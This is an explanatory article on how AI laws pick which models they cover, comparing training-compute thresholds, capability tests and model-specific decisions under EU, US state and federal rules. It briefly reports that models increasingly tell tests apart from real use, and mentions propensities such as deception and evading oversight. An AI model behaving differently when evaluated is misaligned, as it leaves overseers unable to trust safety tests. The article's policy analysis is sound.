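# Model-specific and capability-class rules in AI regulation

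## What an AI rule can apply to

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) can apply to individual models, classes of models or developers. Under a model-specific rule, an official approves a particular model, blocks it or orders it off the market, much as a drug regulator rules on one drug at a time. A class rule applies to every model that meets a general criterion, without a separate decision on each one. The criterion is usually the amount of computation used to train the model, or the model's measured skill at something dangerous. A developer-based rule applies to a company because of its size, spending or activity, whatever model it is working on.

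Lawmakers began with rules for classes of AI models. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024) compares definitions from a US executive order, the European Union's AI Act and a vetoed California bill, all of which include an amount of computation. Governments have since also made decisions about single models. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions government directives that required the AI company Anthropic to withdraw earlier versions of its two strongest models.

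### From weights to products

An AI model is a program that takes an input, such as a typed question, and computes an output, such as an answer. The leading models are neural networks, in which numbers pass through many layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. Developers train the network by running examples through it and using an algorithm to adjust the weights a little when the output is wrong. The model's abilities come from this process, not from instructions written by programmers. The finished weights are stored as a very large file of numbers, and anyone who has that file and the hardware to run it has the model.

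The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, describes training in stages. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound through the network. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then adapts the base model to its intended use. One method is fine-tuning, or further training on narrower material, such as radiological images. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model's outputs are scored and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores come from human raters or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer.

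A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it, each roughly one addition or multiplication. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, and 100,000 such chips would need about twelve days.

A safeguard is a measure that a developer adds to a model or service to prevent harmful use. Some safeguards are built into the model's weights through post-training, such as training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons. Others operate outside the model, such as a filter, often a separate AI system called a classifier, that checks each request or answer and can block it without changing the main model's weights. For this reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI assembles from several models,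 a chat window, web access and content processing.

One set of weights can become several products. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, both on the same underlying model. Classifiers in Fable 5 look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities, and route these to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave the cyberdefenders Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and planned a version for biology researchers that kept those safeguards but removed the biology and chemistry ones. The current versions follow the same pattern, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

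The safeguards change what a tester measures. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on offensive cybersecurity tasks with its classifiers set to block, the model made no progress. The blogger paddo (2026) noted in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that the September versions of Fable and Mythos, which have identical weights, scored 5.1 points apart on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The cybersecurity safeguards had also triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A regulator who tested only the public product would learn what the weights and filters do together, but little about what someone could do with stolen weights.

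### The trigger and the object of the decision

Arguments about AI law often conflate what triggers a rule with what the rule's requirements cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) separate the two in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They propose triggering regulation by features of the company, such as research spending above $1 billion a year, but they point out that a statute could use a model as the trigger and still regulate the whole firm. For example, any developer that had trained one model with 10^26 FLOP might have to guard against sabotage by its own staff, which is not a feature of any model.

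Three triggers for models are common. The first is training compute, which a developer can estimate before training starts. The second is capability, which can't be firmly established until the model at least partly exists and can be tested. The third is a regulator's decision, with or without a published standard. In the EU, the European Commission can designate a model by reference to listed criteria. In the United States, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of advanced models on criteria it has not specified.

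Once a rule applies, the regulator may have to make a decision about one model, set terms for all models in the class, or supervise the company. Any trigger can be paired with any of these tasks. The nine hypothetical rules below show the combinations.

| What triggers the rule | One model | All models in the class | The company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Each model above 10^26 FLOP needs its own release permit | Every developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP publishes safety tests | A developer with one such model must vet staff throughout the firm |
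| Capability | A model that passes a hacking test goes to officials for individual review | Every model that passes the test must have a filter | A developer with one such model reports each quarter on all its work |
| Regulator's decision | Officials block or recall a named model | Officials designate a model, which then falls under the standard duties of a class | Officials designate a model, and its developer must appoint a chief risk officer |

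People tend to overlook the top left cell. A compute threshold, meaning an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, can determine which models officials must examine individually under a licensing system, even though it sounds like a class rule. In the bottom row, by contrast, a decision about a single model only places it in a class. A person can therefore hold any combination of views on whether 10^26 is the right number and whether officials should approve models one by one.

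The rules in the right-hand column regulate companies, but a model triggers them. In a strictly developer-based rule, the trigger is itself a fact about the company, such as the $1 billion threshold in Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal.

Existing industries combine rules for products and rules for institutions in different ways, and Ball and Ramakrishnan offer a reason. Drug rules apply to individual products because a firm usually cannot make a medicine more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Much financial regulation applies to institutions because a failure in a bank's processes can quickly make a safe product risky. They group advanced AI with banking. The Fable case suggests that it belongs partly in each group, because the model's weights stay fixed until the developer trains them further, but the developer can loosen a filter at any time.

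### Capability, propensity and safeguard

A legislature's concerns also affect the choice. A model's capability is what it can do when someone tries to get its best performance. Its propensity is what it tends to do in ordinary use, such as refuse, deceive or follow harmful instructions. The two can differ widely. A model might be able to write working attack code but decline nearly every time a user asks for it, and when it does comply, a filter might catch the code before it reaches the user. Whether a request leads to harm can therefore depend on the model's capability, its propensity and the filter, and a test of one does not settle the other two.

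The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already distinguishes capabilities from propensities, and developers have to consider both as sources of risk. The law firm BCLP lists offensive cyber skill and the ability to evade human oversight among the capabilities, and misalignment with human intent, unreliability, lawlessness and discriminatory bias among the propensities. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says the code also covers "affordances", roughly the tools and access a model has in use.

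Training compute is much more closely related to some of the things a rule can apply to than to others. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, so a class defined by compute will sort models by capability at least roughly. Even for capability, Bullock and colleagues caution that compute is only a proxy, and that capability is itself a proxy for risk, so a definition based on compute can drift from its purpose. One cause of drift is already visible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone.

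Compute is linked even more weakly to propensity. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a future model's tendency to deceive might depend less on its training compute than on particular training techniques, including some forms of reinforcement learning. Compute has almost no bearing on outside safeguards, since a developer can add or remove a filter without any training.

A legislature worried about stolen or freely downloadable weights should focus mostly on capability, and should not exempt a model from the class because its developer has added filters. President Biden's 2023 executive order took this approach. Bullock and colleagues note that a model could meet the order's main definition even if users received it with technical safeguards. If the worry is that a product will behave badly in daily use, somebody has to examine the product itself.

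A class rule can still cover propensities and safeguards through the duties it imposes, such as requiring every developer in the class to test for deception and install filters. But the developer then examines the model and officials see the results later, if at all, whereas under individual approval officials examine the model before it goes on sale.

Testing is difficult under either arrangement. A model may score low on a capability test only because the tester did not try hard enough. Good behavior in a propensity test is weaker evidence than it looks because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Some findings still carry over between products. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 for misaligned behavior and expected a similar level in Fable 5 because the weights were the same. Nobody could make that inference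 about resistance to misuse, which depends heavily on the filters.

### Two invented models

Two hypothetical models, A and B, are useful for comparing rule designs. A's developer trained it with 2×10^26 FLOP. A different developer trained B with 5×10^24 FLOP, one fortieth as much, and used A's outputs as training material. A solves 80 of 100 tasks in finding software vulnerabilities, and B solves 74. Of 100 tasks in planning laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, A solves 70 and B solves 35.

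B uses a real technique called distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. It also notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned its V3 model on reasoning outputs from another of its models, R1, reportedly for about $10,000, excluding pre-training. Distillation needs a teacher, so it cannot by itself surpass the best existing model, but it can spread that model's abilities cheaply. Anthropic says it screens Fable 5's traffic because distillation might reproduce near-frontier abilities in other models that lack the safeguards.

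A compute rule with any threshold between 5×10^24 and 2×10^26 FLOP separates A from B, and the best-known legal thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26, both fall in that range. Only A has duties under such a rule, although B is nearly as good at finding vulnerabilities. The law could try to close the gap by counting the compute behind B's training data, which Ball and Ramakrishnan list among the unsettled questions of measurement. If B's total included everything that went into training A, it would come to 2.05×10^26 FLOP and pass both thresholds. If it included only the compute that A used to produce the outputs, it might barely increase.

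A capability rule may put models A and B in the same class. A threshold of 70 on the vulnerability test includes both models, while a threshold of 77 includes only A, as does a threshold of 50 on the laboratory test. Whether the rule groups them therefore depends on which skill it covers and where the threshold is set. It also depends on whether anyone has tested B, since its modest training run would give officials little reason to do so.

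A model-specific rule requires officials to examine A and B separately instead of sorting them into classes. Little of their work on A will carry over to B. If B's developer trained it only on A's helpful answers, for example, B may have picked up the skill but few of the refusals. Officials must also specify what their decision covers. If A's developer sells a filtered version to the public and an unfiltered one to vetted laboratories, an approval of "A" could mean the weights or either product. If B's developer plans to publish the weights for download, officials must examine B before release, because downloaded copies can't be recalled.

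## Classes defined by training compute

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois use training compute to decide which AI models are subject to extra duties. The developer adds up the operations used to train a model, and the duties apply if the total is higher than a threshold set by law.

### Counting the operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate the total. One starts from the model's design. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As each token passes forward through the network, the computer uses every weight in about one multiplication and one addition. Working backward to find out how each weight should change takes about twice as many operations. That makes roughly six operations per weight per token, so:

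training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, has 405 billion of them, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore 6 × (405×10^9) × (15.6×10^12), or about 3.8×10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI models, gives the same figure. This is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little more than a third of California's threshold of 10^26. Meta would have needed to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

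The formula works for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token, but many newer models use only a fraction of theirs. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion per token, and Epoch AI puts its training compute at 4.8×10^24 FLOP. Putting all 235 billion into the formula would give a total almost eleven times larger and wrongly place the model above the EU threshold.

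In the other method, the developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, training a model took 370,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, this comes to about 6.5×10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, 10^25 FLOP would take 5.6 million chip-hours, or about 23 days on 10,000 chips.

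Developers may use either method, or a different one, if they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer could therefore report 9×10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true total was 1.17×10^25. That imprecision affects only models close to the threshold, and the choice of which operations to count can matter far more.

### What goes into the total

The AI Act's preamble mentions pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training material produced by an AI model. Under the Commission's general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

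The developer counts the operations used to generate private synthetic data, including those for samples it discarded. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the operations for all 100. It doesn't count the operations used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public material.

The developer also counts the compute used to produce any existing weights that it merges into the new model. It can leave out compute used for safety testing, failed experiments with synthetic data, and exploratory research that contributes only to the staff's knowledge. It can also leave out compute used to train a parent model for distillation or auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

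Because of this last exclusion, the developer of the hypothetical model B, which was trained on the outputs of the much larger model A, does not count the 2×10^26 FLOP that went into training A. If the outputs are private, the developer does count the operations A used to generate them. Generating text requires only the forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter per token. If A had a trillion parameters and generated 100 billion tokens, this would add 2×10^23 FLOP to B's 5×10^24, leaving B at about half the EU threshold.

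The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. California's SB 53 has a shorter rule for counting compute, which includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It does not mention synthetic data.

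### Thresholds and duties

The EU has two classes, one inside the other. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as "general-purpose" if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or make images or video from text. Developers of these models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Under Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities," which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. Developers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

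The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before the main run begins, which means it can learn of a model before the model is trained.

The American threshold of 10^26 training operations comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Companies developing models above it had to tell the government about current and planned work, report how they protected the weights, and share the results of "red-teaming," in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same threshold in SB 53 that September, and New York and Illinois followed.

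| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report for each new model, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers; large developers also publish a safety framework | January 2026 |
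| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | 10^26 operations | Large developers publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Publish transparency reports, report incidents, protect whistleblowers; large developers also adopt a safety framework and hire an independent auditor each year | First duties January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |

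Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the state laws a de facto national standard because they are so similar and developers release their best models nationwide. Illinois's main addition is an annual audit, which neither of the other states requires (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Crossing 10^26 adds few requirements for an individual model in these states. An Illinois transparency report gives the model's release date, languages, intended uses and general restrictions, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, and a developer can include these in the "system card" that most leading companies already publish. Large developers also include a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments. The safety framework and the audit apply to the company, and Illinois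 reserves most of its duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU requires more work on each model, because the developer must keep assessing and reducing the model's risks for as long as it is in use.

### The case for compute as a first filter

All these laws use training compute, which measures neither a model's danger nor its capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defense of this approach. It starts from scaling laws, the regular relationships that researchers have found between a model's training compute and its loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability. Greater capability raises risk because the model can do more damage if someone misuses it or it pursues the wrong goals, and because more people come to rely on it, so its failures do more harm.

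Heim and Koessler acknowledge that other measures track risk more closely, and their argument for compute is mostly practical. Regulators can have an estimate before training, when there are no test results and no users to count, and the calculation costs little. A cloud company that rents out the chips could check the figure without learning the developer's technical secrets. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, a high threshold also spares small companies.

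They therefore conclude that compute should determine which models get a closer look, through notification, testing and risk assessment, and that the results should determine which safeguards a model needs. A regulator could still require some precautions on the basis of compute alone, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which a group of academics prepared for Governor Gavin Newsom in 2025, took a similar position. It found compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on cost, but recommended combining it with other measures for most purposes.

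Heim and Koessler's proposal that regulators count only pre-training compute is now out of date. They made it partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total, and at most about 14 percent in the large cases that they knew of. They also noted that the scaling laws described pre-training, and that counting again after every round of fine-tuning would be impractical. But around September 2024 developers learned to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with much more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training in eight months, and a count of pre-training alone would then miss about half the total.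 Epoch did not expect such growth to last much more than a year. The EU and California rules include post-training, so they are less affected by this change.

### Efficiency, use and specialized models

The most common objection to compute thresholds is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations, as they have with reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that the new post-training methods let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding.

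Comparisons between companies show the same thing more starkly. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, scores 147 on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many capability tests, and Epoch estimates its training compute at 5×10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released nine months later, scores 150 with an estimated 9.7×10^24 FLOP. The scores' margins of error overlap, so the two models are about equally capable, although DeepSeek V4 Pro used perhaps a fiftieth of the compute. Grok 4 is over every threshold in the table above, while DeepSeek V4 Pro is just under the lowest. However, Epoch considers compute estimates with Grok 4's confidence label accurate only to within a factor of 30, and those with DeepSeek V4 Pro's label to within a factor of 10.

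Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency improves gradually, so a regulator has time to lower the threshold. This argument works for slow, steady progress but is less convincing for reasoning training, where one family of techniques reduced the compute needed by about the same factor that separates the EU threshold from the American ones.

A second objection is that the EU threshold and the old executive order both ignore inference-time compute, the computation a finished model uses when it answers. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and keeps the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a skill requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model with enough inference-time compute.

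Adding inference compute to the count would not solve this, because a model has no fixed amount of it. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8×10^14 FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. Generating 10,000 attempts of 100,000 tokens each with the same weights would take about 8×10^20 FLOP, a million times as much. The total depends on how much each user is willing to spend, so the developer cannot know it before training, and can never know it if people download the model.

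Defenders of thresholds can answer that training compute only has to identify which models to test, and that testers can then give those models a generous compute budget. Ansari also accepts training compute as a preliminary screen. This works for models above the threshold, but nobody has to test a smaller model that becomes dangerous only when someone runs it with a lot of compute.

A compute threshold can cover harmless specialized models and miss dangerous ones. A company could use 10^24 FLOP to train a model that only plays chess or predicts the weather, so the Commission excludes models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, however much compute went into them. Missing dangerous models is harder to fix. A small model trained on biological data might help someone design a pathogen, but when Epoch AI looked for biology models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025, it found none. Heim and Koessler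 leave such models partly to other laws, while Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A lower threshold like this covers more of the dangerous models, but a regulator has to know in advance which fields need one.

### How many models cross the thresholds

A fixed threshold also covers more models each year. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Training GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, took about 2×10^25 FLOP, and training Grok 4 a little over two years later took around 24 times as much.

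In spring 2025, two groups tried to forecast how many models this would bring over the thresholds. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected the world's total AI compute, assumed that 30 to 40 percent of it would go to training released models, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started from the cost of the largest training run, then estimated how many other models would come close to it.

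| Forecast | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | 165 (90% interval 103–306) | 81 (90% interval 45–148) |
| Epoch AI, start of 2027 | – | About 30 (10 to 80 across scenarios) |
| Epoch AI, 2030 | – | 235 (61 to 528 across scenarios) |

Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might have been. Of the 33, only Grok 3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch has since added Grok 4, whose training run it describes as the largest known.

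That looks well short of the 30 or so models forecast for January 2027, but the count is a poor test of the forecast because the leading companies mostly no longer publish their training compute. Epoch AI's 2026 data include no compute estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which score well above Grok 4. Epoch has filled some earlier gaps by estimating compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In one check, it put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5×10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold, when the true figure was 7.9×10^24, below it. The Commission can count more reliably than Epoch because developers have to send it their own figures.

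The number of models with legal duties will differ from any of these counts. It could be lower because, as Kumar and Manning note, some models above a threshold never go on sale in the EU, and the Act may not cover video generators. It could be higher because companies that modify someone else's model may acquire duties of their own, and neither forecast includes them.

Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that would cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. If Grok 4 is the largest, the threshold would now be 5×10^25 FLOP, and Llama 3.1 405B would fall below it. The rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with little growth, so regulators would have a steadier workload. Developers would find their duties harder to predict, because those duties would depend on the size of a rival's training run, which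 the rival might keep secret.

The AI Act sets a fixed threshold and requires the Commission to update it, but the Commission has not yet changed it. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one. In September, Ansari still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force.

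It isn't clear whether the EU should raise or lower its threshold. Growing efficiency is a reason to lower it, while the growing number of models, many from smaller companies, is a reason to raise it. Raising it to 10^26 would match the American states' threshold, and the EU would no longer presume that Llama 3.1 405B poses systemic risk. Lowering it to 5×10^24 would cover DeepSeek V4 Pro, if Epoch's estimate is right, but also Qwen-2.5 72B, a much older model that is no longer near the frontier.

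## Classes defined by measured capability

A capability threshold classifies a model by how well it does on a test. Such a rule can cover a small model that is good at hacking and leave out a huge one that isn't, which a compute threshold can't do. But capability is much harder to measure than training compute.

### How a test score becomes a legal class

The regulator starts by choosing a dangerous ability, and a narrow choice will miss other dangers. A rule based on the ability to find software vulnerabilities would treat the hypothetical models A and B as near equals, even though A is twice as good at planning laboratory work with pathogens.

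A rule that defines a class by a measured ability needs a test of that ability. The test's tasks may be a poor measure of what a model can do in practice. For example, a model might find planted bugs in short programs but be unable to break into a defended network. The model may also have seen the answers in training, so a high score could reflect memory rather than ability.

The tester has to get the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. Elicitation takes good instructions, suitable tools and enough time, and mistakes usually make the score too low. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) gives an example from its data on 33 models. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored 7 percent on GPQA-diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions on which guessing would score about 25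 percent. R1 kept running out of its allotted tokens before it submitted an answer. A regulator who took the results at face value would have ranked it below Llama 2 7B, a much older and weaker model.

The next step is to set the cut-off. No test has a score at which a model suddenly becomes dangerous, so choosing the number means judging how much risk to accept. Finally, an official assigns the model to the class and has to specify which version of the model, with which tools, the decision covers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them.

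Chance matters most near the cut-off. Suppose that the 100 vulnerability tasks are a random sample from a large pool, and that A can solve 80 percent of the pool and B 74 percent. The standard error of a score, or its typical distance from the true figure, is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of the pool that the model can solve and n is the number of tasks in the test. For B this comes to √(0.74 × 0.26 / 100), or about 4.4 points. If the class includes every model that scores at least 77, B has about a 29 percent chance of being wrongly included and A has about a 19 percent chance of being wrongly left out. If each model gets its own random sample of tasks, the test will admit the weaker model and exclude the stronger one about one time in 18.

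With 1,000 tasks, B's standard error falls to 1.4 points, and its chance of being wrongly put in the class falls to less than 2 percent. Extra tasks don't help with a badly chosen test or weak elicitation, because those errors don't average out. A regulator that thinks missing a dangerous model is worse than burdening a safe one can also lower the cut-off. With a cut-off of 70, A would be missed less than 1 percent of the time, but B would usually be in the class too.

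### Executive Order 14409

The US government adopted a capability threshold in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, of June 2, 2026. Much of the order is about cyber defense. It directs agencies to protect government networks, sets up a clearinghouse where officials and companies coordinate the search for software flaws, and aims to improve security tools for places such as rural hospitals and community banks.

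Section 3, which deals with AI models, gave the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' advanced cyber capabilities. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others.

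The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the model is released to other trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. Press reports often describe it incorrectly as 30 days before public release.

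Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* says this rules out an "FDA for AI," the drug-style approval that people in Washington had been discussing. It also argues that a government test of dangerous capability is a stronger basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order provided.

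Others believe the government has created a licensing system anyway. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* takes this view largely because the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models later in June. A critic who had made the same argument when President Trump signed the order says in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the loss of public access to Fable confirms it. Section 3(c) leaves room for de facto licensing because it limits only what Section 3 authorizes. Agencies keep their powers under other laws, such as the export controls used against Anthropic.

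The order combines a class rule with model-specific decisions, because the NSA's director applies a general threshold to one model at a time. The threshold isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the director applies the same standard to everyone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which don't depend on AI developers for money, act as independent assessors while government agencies keep the final decision. That would address the risk of error without making the test public.

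### The unpublished framework

The administration said it completed the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline. Three days later, it went over the document with companies at the White House, but it did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reported that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that the framework doesn't clearly define the last two criteria. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible.

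This definition is quite different from a score on a cyber test because "state-of-the-art" depends on what other models can do, and "closed-source" describes how the developer distributes the model. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, would be exempt even if its hacking score matched a covered model's. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) points out that this seems to exempt the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering adding open-weight models.

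The main complaints from smaller and open-source developers are that they don't know the rules and that customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved." Semafor reported industry concern that firms outside the briefing might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. On September 9, more than two dozen advocacy groups argued in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies. The exclusion wasn't complete, since Fortune (2026) reported that a variety of smaller companies attended the August meeting. Some smaller developers may also benefit from being left out, because they avoid the review.

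The government has said little in reply. An official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and that it had no duty to "broadcast" a document just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records, as Allen (2026) describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Its grounds for withholding the framework now included national security.

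The list of withheld records includes 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The earliest is from June 25, so the government was treating at least one model as covered five weeks before the date on the framework.

The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* suggests that attackers could learn from a published framework what the government checks and what it doesn't, which is a better argument for secrecy than the administration had offered by then. This is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but a weaker one for hiding who conducts the review, how long it takes and which kinds of model it covers, since developers need those facts to plan.

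### Fixed, relative and listed criteria

A rule can define a capability class by a fixed level of a dangerous ability, by distance from the best current models, or by a list of traits. The EU AI Act takes the second approach. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models."

Small differences in wording can change which models count as frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, described them at its 2023 launch as models that exceed the most advanced existing models. Read literally, this covers a model only until a better one comes out. Brundage and colleagues include any general-purpose model no more than a year behind the state of the art.

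The table applies these definitions to models A and B, which score 80 and 74 on the vulnerability test. In this example, the best model scores 85 today, up from 72 a year ago, and will score 95 a year from now.

| Criterion | In the class today | In the class a year from now |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed score of 70 | A and B | A and B |
| Exceeds the best existing model | Neither | Neither |
| Matches or exceeds "the most advanced" models | Depends on which models count as most advanced | Probably neither |
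| No more than a year behind the best | A and B | Neither |

A fixed threshold suits a specific danger. If a model that scores 70 can break into a hospital's network, it remains just as dangerous to the hospital when another model scores 95, unless the hospital's defenses have improved. But the class will keep growing as ordinary models reach that level. A relative threshold keeps the class small and focuses attention on new models, whose abilities people understand least. It also removes the duties attached to older models, even though those models can still do everything they could before.

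The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. Listing traits lets lawmakers name an ability before anyone has built a good test for it. However, someone still has to decide how much of a trait brings a system under the ban, and a loose description can cover far more than lawmakers intended. *Reason* magazine argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalize today's AI.

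### A capability score for the EU

The EU's definition doesn't include a method for comparing a model with "the most advanced" ones. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren proposed one in their study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but the Commission has not endorsed it.

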